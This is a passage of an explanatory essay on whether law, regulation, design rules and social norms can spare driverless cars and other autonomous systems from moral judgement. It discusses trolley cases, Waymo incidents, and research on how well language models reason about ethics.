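# Law and custom in place of machine moral judgement: can constraints keep autonomous systems out of moral decisions?

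## What a morally fraught situation is, and four ways to spare a machine from judging it

Autonomous systems are machines and programs that act without a person directing each step. Driverless cars are the best-known kind. Others work in hospitals and armies, or carry out tasks on a computer for a user. Because these systems can hurt people, researchers in machine ethics want to build ones that reason about right and wrong. Some philosophers, lawyers and engineers think this is unnecessary. They argue that law, engineering rules and social custom can keep a system out of moral decisions, or settle those decisions in advance. Most of the writing on both sides is about cars.

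### The boy and the ball

In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz imagines a driverless car on a busy street. A boy runs out in front of it after a ball he has dropped. The car's software calculates that braking alone will not save him and that the car can miss him only by steering into a parked car. Staying on course will probably kill the boy, and swerving will probably kill the person sitting in the parked car. Scheutz asks what a human driver would do but does not answer, and he notes that the comparison is imperfect because a human driver would also be trying to stay alive.

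Two features make this a *morally fraught situation*. Whatever the car does or fails to do may wrong or harm someone, and reasonable people may disagree about what is right. Scheutz relies on the first feature when he writes that any ordinary decision can turn into a morally charged one. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, object that potential harm alone is too broad a criterion. Industrial robots have killed people. An internet-connected fridge or kettle can leak personal data, which could lead to someone losing a mortgage, but nobody concludes that a kettle needs moral judgement. The second feature excludes the kettle, since people do not disagree about whether it should leak data.

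It also excludes many situations that are merely dangerous. On 23 January 2026 an empty Waymo robotaxi in Santa Monica, California, hit a nine-year-old girl who had run out between stopped cars near an elementary school. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary findings that the car was travelling at 17 mph and that the girl reported minor injuries. Waymo's own account, *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), adds that the car braked to under 6 mph before it touched her, and that by the company's model an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The scene is very like Scheutz's, but without the person in the parked car. Nothing in the board's findings suggests that braking put anyone else at risk, so once the girl was in the road there was little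 to disagree about, though people could still disagree about how fast the car should have been going.

Situations that aren't deadly can be fraught too. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) covers ordinary driving in which people's interests conflict and no course of action is clearly best. An example might be deciding how long a robotaxi should block a narrow street while a frail passenger climbs out.

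The car would need *machine moral judgement* to work out the answer for itself. This is the ability to decide what to do by weighing the moral considerations in the case at hand. The car might compare the two deaths, consider whether steering into a bystander is worse than failing to stop for the boy, and choose on that basis. A car without this ability might brake just as hard for the boy, because its engineers programmed it to brake for anything in its path.

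### Moor's kinds of ethical agent

The philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, ranks agents by how large a role ethics plays in their internal workings. The lowest are *ethical impact agents*, whose actions have good or bad consequences, intended or not. A digital watch is one if it gets its owner to appointments on time. *Implicit ethical agents* have ethical considerations, usually safety or security, built into their design. Moor's examples are the cockpit alarm that warns a pilot of the ground and the cash machine that pays out the right sum and limits daily withdrawals. He describes this as built-in virtue, and says that machines can also have built-in vice, as when a virus makes a home computer send spam.

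An *explicit ethical agent* can identify the ethically relevant facts in many kinds of situation and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. In Moor's phrase, it acts from ethics, not merely according to ethics. In 2009 he called a sophisticated one futuristic and gave the example of a robot that might one day decide whom to help first after a hurricane. A candidate today is an AI assistant that will talk through whether to tell a friend an unwelcome truth. *Full ethical agents* also make such judgements, but they have consciousness, intentionality (thoughts that are about things) and free will as well. Normal adult humans are the standard example.

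The distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents is the one that matters here, but Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, grants that it may sometimes be only a matter of degree, and that one machine can be of more than one kind.

Scheutz goes through the steps by which a designer gets pushed across it. Start with a robot that follows a rule of the form "in situation S, do A", and suppose that A is morally wrong in S. The designer can write a list of impermissible actions, ImpAct, and make the robot skip anything on it. But then the robot may simply stand there, and standing there may be wrong too. So the designer puts "do nothing" on the list as well and has the robot choose from what remains:

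PermAct(S) = {A : A is available in S, and A is not in ImpAct}

The robot performs whichever action in this set has the highest utility, meaning the highest score on its numerical scale of better and worse. This still looks like implicit ethics, since a person wrote the list. The scheme fails when the set is empty, as it is in the case of the boy and the ball, because any sensible list forbids both hitting a pedestrian and ramming an occupied car.

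The robot could fall back on the best-scoring of the forbidden actions, but the score may measure the wrong things. Scheutz describes a robot that could carry a badly wounded person straight to hospital but instead calls for help and waits, because carrying takes too much energy. A designer can add moral penalties to the score, but then somebody has to decide how to weigh them against ordinary ones such as energy use. The robot will also often lack information about who could be hurt or how badly, and in traffic it has no time to gather it.

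Scheutz concludes that robots need explicit moral reasoning. Those who would rely on law and custom can start from the same empty set and conclude instead that people should keep the machine out of such situations or decide what it does in them. Their strategy is to keep machines as implicit agents, though Moor thought that aiming only for such agents was "to be content with too little".

### In the situation without holding the decision

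An implicit machine can still be involved in a life-and-death matter. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins therefore separate being in a morally charged situation from being delegated a *moral role*, the task of making the moral decision. Their example is a therapy dog in a home for the elderly. The dog could hurt the frail residents, so its handlers train it to be safe and reliable, but nobody demands that it reason about ethics.

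Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's machine example is Corti, a Danish company's software that listens to emergency calls. They describe it as detecting the risk of a heart attack, but it was built to detect cardiac arrest, in which the whole heart stops beating. The World Economic Forum's *This AI detects cardiac arrests during emergency calls* (2018) explains the difference. The software displays its findings to the dispatcher, who decides what to do. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins conclude that, although the stakes are extremely high, the moral role belongs to the human, who is in charge and carries all the responsibility.

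*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of a machine-learning model of this type at Copenhagen's emergency service. When the model suspected a cardiac arrest, dispatchers saw an alert on half the calls, and they were free to ignore it. Across all the calls it processed, the model caught 85.0% of cardiac arrests and the dispatchers 77.5%. In the trial, however, dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the arrests with alerts and 90.5% of those without, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than one alert in five was correct, which may be part of why the dispatchers did not rely on them. The decision plainly stayed with the dispatchers, and the alerts did not measurably improve it.

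Software seems to have a good deal more say in who gets an ambulance in Seattle than in Copenhagen, though the official division of roles is the same. *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) reports that since December 2023 Corti's software has prompted the city's dispatchers to send some callers to a nurse line instead of sending an ambulance right away. Those callers may wait hours if they turn out to need an ambulance. The fire department told Beekman that the dispatcher "still has the ultimate authority" and that nobody is penalised for ignoring a prompt. Diversions to the nurse line nonetheless rose by 32%. Corti says the increase was in line with the department's protocols, and the figure doesn't show whether dispatchers deferred to the software or agreed with it on reflection. Even so, a machine can do some of the work that goes with a moral role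 it doesn't officially have.

### Laws, regulations, design rules and norms

A *constraint* is anything that keeps a system in its proper role by limiting what it may do or where people may use it. Constraints differ in who makes them and in what happens when someone breaks them.

| Constraint | Who makes it | How it is enforced | Can it be broken? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Legislatures, and courts through their rulings | Police and courts: fines, prosecution, damages | Yes, and a court may excuse the breach |
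| Regulation | A government agency, using powers that a legislature gave it | Investigations, recalls, loss of a permit | Yes |
| Design rule | The maker's engineers, sometimes because a law or regulation requires it | The hardware or software itself | Not at will, though it can malfunction or miss a case |
| Social norm | Nobody in particular; people follow it because they expect others to | Disapproval | Yes |

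Drivers break speed limits, which are laws, every day, but they can't break a design rule such as a speed limiter, which caps the car's speed however hard they press the pedal. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022), a joint work of Ford engineers and Chris Gerdes of Stanford, describes an opportunity for legislatures. If automated cars comply with the traffic code by design, a legislature can change what the cars do by changing the code, which it can't count on with human drivers.

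Being able to break a law is occasionally useful. D'Amato and colleagues point out that US appeals courts have accepted the avoidance of human harm as a defence for speeding. This is the *necessity defence*, which applies when breaking a rule was the only reasonable way to avoid a greater and imminent harm. A speed limiter has no such exception unless an engineer added one.

Turning a law into a design rule also takes some judgement. The Uniform Vehicle Code, the model for US state traffic laws, requires drivers to keep a "reasonable and prudent" distance from the vehicle in front. Software needs that distance as a number, which the law does not give, so engineers have to choose one.

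A design rule can fail to carry out the law it is meant to implement. State traffic laws tell drivers to stop for a school bus that has its stop sign out, and Waymo's software is supposed to make its cars do so. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, opened a recall query into 2,895 of the company's vehicles over school-bus violations. Waymo had already recalled its software in 2025, and Chen (2026), in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, reports that the regulator now doubts whether the recall worked. The law was clear enough, and no car chose to defy it. The regulator is asking whether the design rule makes the cars follow the law.

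### Four measures, applied to the boy and the ball

*Prevention* means designing and regulating a system so that the fraught situation does not arise. Scheutz's car faces a dilemma only because braking cannot save the boy. If it had slowed down beside the parked cars enough to stop for anything that might come out from between them, it would have missed him without putting the person in the parked car at risk. NHTSA raised a similar question after the Santa Monica crash. The car hit the girl in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone, so its 17 mph was within the posted limit. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) nevertheless opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", given the school, the time of day and the children nearby.

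*Restriction* limits the places, tasks or targets for which people may use a system. A driverless car has an *operating domain* (engineers say "operational design domain"), which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and tasks for which its makers designed it and the authorities approved it. If the authorities exclude streets with parked cars and playing children from that domain, the boy still runs after his ball, but any car that meets him has a human driver. Prevention would have changed how the driverless car drove down the street, whereas restriction keeps it off the street and leaves any dilemma to the human driver.

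With *reservation*, the driverless car is on the street and the boy is in front of it, but a human must decide whether to swerve. That person could be behind the wheel or at a remote desk. This is the Corti arrangement applied to driving, and it requires more than having a person somewhere in the system. Waymo had a remote agent in Michigan on the day of the Santa Monica crash, but the agent did not make the decision to brake. The agent called 911 after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb.

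Lawmakers or courts can also answer the question beforehand, with a rule specifying what the car must do, such as "brake as hard as possible, and never steer into an occupied vehicle". With this approach, called *advance settlement*, people make the moral judgement, perhaps years earlier, and the car carries it out. D'Amato and colleagues think existing US law already contains an answer. They draw three rules from it, in order of rank: the car keeps its *duty of care* (the legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm others) to all road users, it actively avoids harm, and it follows the traffic code. On a natural reading, the car may not save the boy by breaching its duty to the person in the parked car, so it brakes without swerving. Someone who thinks the boy should come first will dislike that result, but the car has nothing left to weigh. How far such a rule keeps a machine implicit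 depends on its wording. "Never steer into an occupied vehicle" keeps it implicit, but "take due care" requires someone to decide what care is due, and the car must do so if the engineers have not.

A fraught situation that arises despite all four measures is a *residual case*. The boy and the ball would be one if the car were on an approved street at a careful speed, no human had time to step in, and no rule covered a parked car with a person inside. Residual cases need not involve split-second decisions. Scheutz also describes a care robot that looks after a largely immobile patient at home and must consult a remote supervisor before giving any medicine, an example of reservation. The patient wakes in excruciating pain and asks for a painkiller that would do no harm, but the wireless connection is down and the supervisor does not answer. The robot must either obey the rule and let the patient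 suffer needlessly, or hand over the drug and so make a decision the rule reserved for a human.

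## The argument that law and custom are enough

People who would keep machines out of moral decisions seldom write down their whole argument. Pieced together from several authors, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Morally fraught situations are rare, and people can recognise them beforehand.
2. Constraints can prevent these situations, keep systems away from them, pass them to human beings or settle them in advance.
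3. The residual cases, which get past all of these measures, are tolerable.
4. Machine moral judgement is unavailable, unreliable or undesirable.
5. So machines need not have it.

Premises 1 to 3 almost establish the conclusion without premise 4. If constraints handle nearly every fraught situation and the remaining cases are tolerable, machines can do without moral judgement even if engineers know how to build it. But whether the remaining cases are tolerable depends on the alternative. People may accept a car that picks its victim blindly if the only other car available reasons badly about ethics, then object to it once they can buy one that reasons better. The claim that the remaining cases are tolerable therefore depends on the claim that machines judge badly or not at all, which is a good deal less plausible now than it was in 2017.

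### Law, the owner's wishes and chance

*Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (Etzioni and Etzioni, 2017), by a sociologist and a computer scientist, gives the most detailed version of the argument. It starts from how people already handle moral choices. Legislatures and courts have made many of these choices for everybody. For example, drivers must stop at stop signs, stay sober and not throw rubbish out of the window. Other choices, such as whether to pick up a hitchhiker or pay extra for cleaner petrol, are left to individuals, who risk at most some disapproval. On this view, a driverless car can obey the speed limit, as a human driver must, without judging whether speeding is wrong.

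For choices that the law leaves open, the car needs information about its owner's preferences. Owners could pick from a menu, as Tesla drivers do when they set the gap to the car in front, but Etzioni and Etzioni point to research on pensions and organ donation in which most people kept the default. Their alternative is an *ethics bot*, a program that infers a person's moral preferences from their online traces and computer files and instructs the car accordingly. If the owner drives a Prius, gives to the Sierra Club (an environmental group) and never buys Styrofoam cups, the bot would have the car fill up with the cleaner petrol and switch off its engine at stops. They think a very simple ethics bot already exists in the Nest thermostat, which monitors a household for a week and then heats the house to suit the people in it. This overstates what the thermostat does, since a preference for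 warm bedrooms is weak evidence of anyone's values. They do describe ethics bots as a research agenda, not a product that is ready to use.

Etzioni and Etzioni say that the ethics bot would have no influence over whether a car speeds past schools, even if its owner likes to, because the bot covers only the choices that society has ruled, "rightly or wrongly", not to be significantly harmful. But legislatures also leave things open because nobody thought of them, or because nobody could find a precise rule to write down. In one of the paper's own examples, the law tells drivers to yield to pedestrians, and the ethics bot would decide how much more room than the legal minimum the car gives them, so the car's owner would set a risk that the pedestrians bear.

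They use the term "outliers" for situations that neither the law nor the bot covers, such as when a metallic balloon flew in front of a driverless car and confused it. In these situations, they would have the car choose at random whom to harm, and *no-fault insurance* (which pays the injured regardless of who was to blame) would compensate the victim. If the situation recurred, people would update the rules. In the case of the boy and the ball, the car would choose at random between the boy and the person in the parked car.

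A coin toss is impartial but not morally neutral. If a family of four were sitting in the parked car, a coin toss would give the four of them together the same chance as the boy, and many people believe that numbers should count. Programming the coin toss is therefore also a case of advance settlement, because the programmer has already decided that numbers don't count.

Etzioni and Etzioni also concede that machines acting truly on their own would have to make moral decisions. They call such machines AI "minds", which replace people, and advise building AI "partners" instead, which help people within limits that people set. The concession matters more now because their example of a mind is Google's plan for a car with no steering wheel or brake pedal. That project became Waymo, whose cars now drive with nobody inside. Their own classification therefore puts the best-known driverless car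 among the machines that need moral judgement, yet they still apply their argument that law and custom are enough to driverless cars.

### Safe machines and responsible people

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask why anyone wants moral machines at all, and they find the reasons given in the literature inadequate. They count six, although their paper discusses seven. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan (2020) respond to each reason.

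| Reason for building moral machines | van Wynsberghe and Robbins | Formosa and Ryan |
|---|---|---|
| They are inevitable, because robots are moving into hospitals, homes and armies | A robot can work in such places without a moral role | Often so, but no human can take over in the instant before a crash |
| They would prevent harm | Sensors, guards and limits on use already do that for lifts, lawnmowers and chainsaws | Safety gives no answer when one person's safety competes with another's |
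| Complex machines behave unpredictably | Restrict the setting: nobody can foresee AlphaGo's next move, but it only plays Go | Nobody can confine a useful car to a game board |
| The public would trust them | An unpredictable machine is an odd thing to ask people to trust | It depends: a weapon with ethical limits built in may be harder to predict than a plain bomb |
| They could refuse immoral orders | It is often unclear what counts as misuse | A machine that can't consider the question does no better |
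| They would reason better than people | That assumes known moral truths, and people who hand over moral decisions may lose the skill | In a crash humans act on instinct, while a car may have time to take moral considerations into account |
| Building them teaches people about morality | Ethical theory has little to do with how people actually reason | One medical-ethics program yielded a principle that, according to its makers, nobody had stated before |

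Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's example in the dispute over immoral orders seems to work against them. A couple have been drinking at home, an argument turns violent, and the woman runs to her car. The car's breathalyser detects the alcohol and stops the engine from starting. They use the story to show how hard it is to say what a moral machine should do. But the breathalyser lock is a design rule, the sort of constraint they prefer to moral machines, and it keeps her from escaping. A court could excuse her for driving drunk under the necessity defence, but the lock allows no exceptions. Formosa and Ryan ask whether that is better than a machine that could try to judge the case. The lock may still be better overall if such emergencies are rare and drunk drivers are good at inventing them, but that would have to be checked against data.

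Some authors reject moral machines for a reason that doesn't depend on how well the machines would perform. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins cite the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who argues that people will own robots, are therefore responsible for them, and should design them as instruments, not moral agents. They also cite Deborah Johnson and Keith Miller, who argue that engineers must design the technology so that responsibility stays "tethered to humans". Otherwise, a company could blame its product for "deciding" to hurt someone.

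### Where safety gives no answer

Scheutz disputes the idea that people can recognise fraught situations beforehand. He argues that the world is open, meaning that things turn up that no designer expected, and that nobody can imagine every use to which people will put a robot. If the robot can learn, the problem gets worse, because its designers control even less of what it does. In one of his everyday examples, a cat jumps onto a stationary robot vacuum cleaner, which starts up, and the frightened cat leaps off and sprains an ankle. In others, a baby doll cries so realistically that it makes a toddler cry, and a warehouse robot stops suddenly to avoid a worker, who runs into it.

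According to Scheutz, all three machines had safety precautions that failed in settings their designers had not considered. This doesn't mean that the machines needed moral judgement, since the vacuum cleaner, for example, just needed a sensor that detects cats.

Scheutz's military example is harder to deal with. A robotic transport vehicle is carrying wounded soldiers when missing comrades call it from behind enemy lines. Going back endangers the wounded, and driving on may leave the others to die. Even a detour to find out how strong the enemy is would put the wounded at risk. Sensors can't solve this, and a list of forbidden actions doesn't help when every option is on it. But an army could require an officer to make the decision. Scheutz writes that morally competent robots are the only way to minimise harm short of prohibiting autonomous robots, which he calls unrealistic. He overlooks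 the options between a ban and a moral machine, including reservation, restriction and advance settlement.

Formosa and Ryan specify more exactly when safe design is not enough, naming three kinds of case. A robot may allow harm by doing nothing, as when a robot that would never push someone into a river fails to pull them out. It may have to weigh one person's safety against another's, like a robotic triage nurse without enough medicine for every patient. Or safety may conflict with another value, as when a patient refuses a drug that would help her. They add the condition that handing the decision to a human must be impossible, too slow, too inefficient or otherwise inappropriate.

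These cases show that "make it safe" is an incomplete instruction, which is a good reply to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, but they are a much weaker objection to relying on law. A legislature can impose a duty to rescue, a hospital can write down its order of priority for scarce medicine, and a rule can make a competent adult's refusal final. In each case, the robot carries out a decision that people have made.

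In one of Formosa and Ryan's own examples, it is hard to tell where rules end and moral judgement begins. They imagine a car that, when a crash is unavoidable, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves into the lane with fewer, because that maximises total happiness. They class it as an explicit ethical agent and think engineers could probably build a crude one today. But a legislature could enact "swerve towards the smaller number", and a car that obeyed the statute would drive the same way. Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, make a similar point to argue against calling such machines moral at all. They argue that a machine whose algorithm expresses ethical rules is still following an algorithm. It can choose means but not its goal, and it works in one domain, whereas moral agency covers every domain.

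If counting people is enough for moral judgement, then the defenders of law and custom object only to who writes the formula, not to moral judgement itself. The real disagreement between the two sides is about cases for which nobody wrote a formula in advance.

### How far the researchers agree

Some researchers who study moral machines want many constraints on them. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects replies to van Wynsberghe and Robbins from eight researchers, who write mostly individually and hold different views. Adam Poulsen would give care robots only "limited moral freedom". In his example, a self-driving wheelchair lets an impatient user take the controls, because independence matters, but locks the user out again just before a collision, because the safety rule always outranks the ethical choice. Susan and Michael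 Anderson, who build ethical decision programs, would not let a machine act alone in a domain where there is no consensus on the right behaviour. Alejandro Rosas thinks more general machines will need moral reasoning one day, but for crash dilemmas he favours cars that just comply with the law.

Rosas's position is very close to advance settlement, and the Andersons' position is very close to restriction. The Andersons would in effect let machines make moral judgements only where people broadly agree on the answer, which rules out many fraught situations.

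Fabio Fossa, another of the eight, has the best argument on the other side. If a task requires moral agency when a person does it, he says, then automating the whole task hands over the moral part too. Corti is not a counterexample, because the human dispatcher still does most of the work. Engineers could make the machine stop whenever a moral question comes up, but then it would no longer be autonomous and fewer people would want it. That leaves a choice between banning driverless cars, building them with no sensitivity to the moral side of driving, and building that sensitivity in. Fossa prefers the last option. He means tools that respect moral limits chosen by people, and he doubts that Bryson or Johnson would object to those. He doesn't consider changing the task. A robotaxi that drives slowly past parked cars still does a taxi's job, and it should face fewer dilemmas than a human driver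 in a hurry.

Martinho, Poulsen and colleagues (2021) tried to map opinion more widely in *Perspectives about artificial moral agents*. They invited 277 scholars who had published on AI ethics to take a survey, and 50 completed it. Each sorted 45 statements on a grid from −5 (disagree most) to +5 (agree most), and a statistical analysis grouped similar sortings into five perspectives. One result, reported in the paper's supplement, seems to count against relying on law and custom. All five perspectives gave a negative score, between −2 and −5, to the statement that safety features, codes of conduct, certification and clear limits on use are sufficient to ensure that machines will not hurt humans.

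However, four of the five perspectives also gave negative scores to the statement that developing moral machines prevents machines from hurting people. The exception was a perspective that only three participants defined. So most of these scholars seem to doubt, reasonably, that either approach can guarantee safety. But "ensure" sets a higher standard than premise 3, which requires only that the remaining harm be tolerable.

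The perspectives split on whether people need machines that are "inherently safe and law abiding" rather than full ethical agents. Two perspectives, defined by 18 participants, ranked this statement at +3 and +4, and the other three, defined by 24, ranked it at −2 or −3. One participant on the negative side wrote that "for autonomous machines we need more than damage control and legal compliance". Martinho and colleagues warn that the method identifies which views exist, not how common they are. Participants also had to rank the statements against each other on a grid, so a low score can mean lukewarm agreement.

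### Evidence from language models

In the late 2010s it was easy to believe that machines could not reason morally. Etzioni and Etzioni rejected the idea of programming a moral theory into a car, because every theory sometimes gives answers that many people find unacceptable. They were equally doubtful about a car that learns from human drivers, since it would learn what drivers commonly do, including road rage, rather than what is ethical. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins wrote that if moral judgement requires emotions, machines with emotions were not on the horizon. In 2019 Alan Winfield, who builds experimental ethical robots, knew of only a handful of such robots, all laboratory prototypes, and none in real use.

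Large language models, the programs behind today's AI assistants, have changed this. Engineers train them on huge amounts of text and then adjust them using human feedback, without having to encode a moral theory. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, write that this training has, up to a point, turned moral reasoning into "a solved problem". Research since then has mostly been about how good the reasoning is and what it consists of.

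Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, gave 12 short moral stories from earlier research to six models and to 22 members of the public, and kept the best human response to each story. Another 590 people then compared responses in pairs on five counts: identifying the morally relevant features, weighing them, giving reasons for them, reaching a clear conclusion and noticing missing information. No model did significantly worse than the human responses on any count, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four. Its lead was modest, since its best result, on identifying relevant features, corresponds to winning about 58% of its comparisons with the human response.

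Ready-made stories leave out most of what doesn't matter, which makes the morally relevant features easier to find. So Kilov and colleagues wrote 12 new stories that hid those features among irrelevant details. On these, several models did significantly worse than people at identifying the relevant features. This experiment is the more important one for a care robot or a self-driving car, since sickrooms and streets are full of irrelevant detail. But the models date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them.

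Zhu and Lazar's study is more recent and more favourable (Seth Lazar is an author of both). It reuses MoReBench, a 2025 collection of 1,000 dilemmas for which professional philosophers wrote marking schemes listing the points a good analysis should contain. Leading models' free-form analyses satisfied only about 60–75% of the schemes. Zhu and Lazar thought this comparison unfair, because the philosophers had listed everything worth considering while the models had written an essay. They asked the models to write their own marking schemes for 100 of the dilemmas, and had another AI model check how many of the philosophers' points appeared in them.

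| Model | Philosophers' points found in the model's own marking scheme (%) | Score of the model's essay (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B (small) | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B (small) | 81.2 | 54.4 |

They also found that 44% of the philosophers' schemes broke the benchmark's requirement that criteria be general. Rewriting those schemes raised the models' essay scores by an average of 18.4 points.

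The small models' performance makes these results less impressive. LLaMA 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a good home computer, beat Gemini 2.5 Pro at writing marking schemes but did far worse at writing essays. Listing what might matter in a dilemma is apparently quite easy for a language model. Zhu and Lazar agree that organising the considerations into a sound answer is a different ability, and it is the one a machine would need when it has to act.

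Other studies give reasons to worry about the reliability of models' moral judgements. Zhu and Lazar cite work by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional context shifted these judgements by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) classifies the explanations of 13 models by stage of moral development, on a scale that runs up to reasoning from universal principles. The explanations fell overwhelmingly in the top two stages, the reverse of the usual human pattern, regardless of the model's size or the dilemma. Some models chose actions that didn't match their high-stage justifications.

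This is why several researchers distinguish moral performance, which is giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is giving them for the right reasons. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) discusses what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, which is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that current models lack moral competence if it requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. They can argue from several incompatible moral standpoints but have no stable one of their own.

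Ben Byford, one of Poulsen's co-authors, thinks it makes little difference whether people call a machine's behaviour moral as long as the outcome is the same. But competence matters for predicting how a machine will behave. A model that has only learned what good answers look like may do well on familiar dilemmas and badly on strange ones. Residual cases are likely to be strange, because lawmakers and engineers have already dealt with the ones they could foresee.

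The word "unavailable" in premise 4 is therefore out of date, at least for written moral reasoning. There is still evidence for "unreliable", although some of it is about old models. Neither Kilov and colleagues nor Zhu and Lazar tested a model that had a second to decide while controlling a vehicle, so their results show little about the case of the boy and the ball.

### If machines can reason well

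Even if the remaining defects disappeared and a machine reasoned about ethics as well as a thoughtful person, Premise 4 could still be true. Machine moral judgement might be undesirable for reasons that have little to do with ability.

The reason Bryson, Johnson and Miller care about is accountability, which Formosa and Ryan treat as a practical problem that lawmakers can solve. The law can hold owners responsible for what their dogs do without assuming that they control every movement, and it could hold a machine's manufacturer or owner responsible in the same way. A compulsory tax or insurance scheme for all users could compensate the victims. This would still leave what the philosopher John Danaher calls a retribution gap, since people who have lost a child may want somebody punished, and an insurance payment is no substitute. Etzioni and Etzioni's no-fault insurance leaves the same gap,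 so the gap is no reason to prefer their scheme. Fixed rules do have the advantage that an investigator can check whether a car followed a written rule, whereas it is much harder to show that a machine weighed a unique situation negligently.

Legitimacy is the harder problem, because reasoning well about a question doesn't give anyone the authority to settle it for other people. Citizens can vote out the legislators who set the speed limit, but they can't vote out a company whose model weighs passengers against pedestrians, even though the company has in effect made a policy for every street its cars use. Formosa and Ryan accept that somebody must decide whether users, manufacturers or regulators choose a machine's ethical settings, but they regard this as a question about how to build moral machines, not whether to build them. They may be right, since legislatures already leave some discretion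 to judges and doctors and could leave some to machines. Until a legislature does so, Etzioni and Etzioni's point that society should make such decisions collectively holds however much the models improve.

The law also aims to treat like cases alike. Consistency used to be an argument for moral machines, because a program doesn't get tired or play favourites, and one program in every car could be more uniform than millions of drivers. The effect of irrelevant emotional detail that Shaw and colleagues found weakens that argument for now. Engineers can work on this defect, though they can hardly do the same for legitimacy. If they fix it, settling the residual cases by coin toss becomes harder to accept, because the alternative would be a machine that decides similar cases the same way, for reasons people can examine.

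## Whether morally fraught situations are rare and easy to recognise

People who say that morally fraught situations are rare are usually thinking of crashes in which a car is bound to hit somebody and the only choice is whom. Philosophers call these *trolley cases*, after Philippa Foot's thought experiment in which the driver of a runaway tram can let it kill five people or steer it onto another track, where it will kill one. The example of the boy and the ball is a trolley case with a car instead of a tram.

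### Forced choices between victims

Etzioni and Etzioni think that scholars who start from trolley cases commit an "outlier fallacy". Lawyers say that hard cases make bad law, because a rule made for extraordinary circumstances tends to work badly in ordinary ones, and Etzioni and Etzioni think the same holds for ethics. This is a good reason not to design everyday driving around trolley cases, but it doesn't justify leaving them out of the design altogether, since a driverless car will do something when one occurs.

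The World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* (2018) lists the conditions that must all hold before a human driver faces a trolley case. The driver must see the crash coming early enough to consider another path, the only other path must also end in a fatal collision, and the driver must still have time to take it. The article describes this combination as vanishingly unlikely and adds that such collisions never appear in the news, let alone in court decisions.

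*Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023), a review of the field, reports the argument against trolley cases that they are unlikely on real roads, difficult to detect, and too hard to respond to reliably. *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* dismisses them as too contrived to inform engineering or policy. In *From Driverless Dilemmas to More Practical Common-Sense Tests for Automated Vehicles* (2021), De Freitas and colleagues find such dilemmas of limited use to engineers and lawyers, but want to rework them into realistic driving tests.

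Nobody seems to have published a count of real forced choices, either from crash databases or from the records of driverless fleets. Axios' *Why the "trolley problem" is the wrong way to think about AVs* (2019) says there is "no evidence" that human drivers face them. But their absence from court decisions proves little. The transport researcher Noah Goodall points out in *Can You Program Ethics Into a Self-Driving Car?* (2016) that courts don't ask why drivers acted as they did in the last moments before a crash, because they put it down to panic or instinct. A driver who did have a choice of victims would probably leave no record of it. Driverless cars could supply the missing evidence. By 2016 California required companies testing them to hand over the sensor data from the 30 seconds before any collision, and researchers could search such data for moments when the car would have hit someone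 whichever way it went.

Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, writes that current systems can't reliably detect a person's age or gender and can't always tell how many people are in front of them. (Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, but wrote the article as a doctoral student.) These limits make it hard for a car to weigh the lives of the people it might hit, but also to follow some of the rules that would spare it the weighing. A car can't reliably obey "never steer into an occupied vehicle" if it can't tell whether the vehicle is occupied, and a car that must leave morally fraught decisions to a human has to recognise in time that it is facing one.

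*Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) summarises an argument by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich that doesn't depend on counting cases. If a car is moving slowly enough to choose between two paths, a trolley case is unlikely to arise, since the car can probably stop or at least avoid killing anyone. If it is moving fast enough for every path to be deadly, it probably no longer has enough control to choose. Those who think trolley cases do occur give examples such as a bus that swerves into the car's lane on a two-lane bridge, leaving the car to hit either the bus or the side of the bridge. There may therefore be a narrow band of speeds and distances in which a car has some control but no good option.

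Even if Himmelreich is right about cars, the argument depends on their speed, so it does not extend to the care robot. When its patient wakes in agony and the supervisor is out of reach, the robot has several minutes to decide and full control of its arm.

### Rare events in a large fleet

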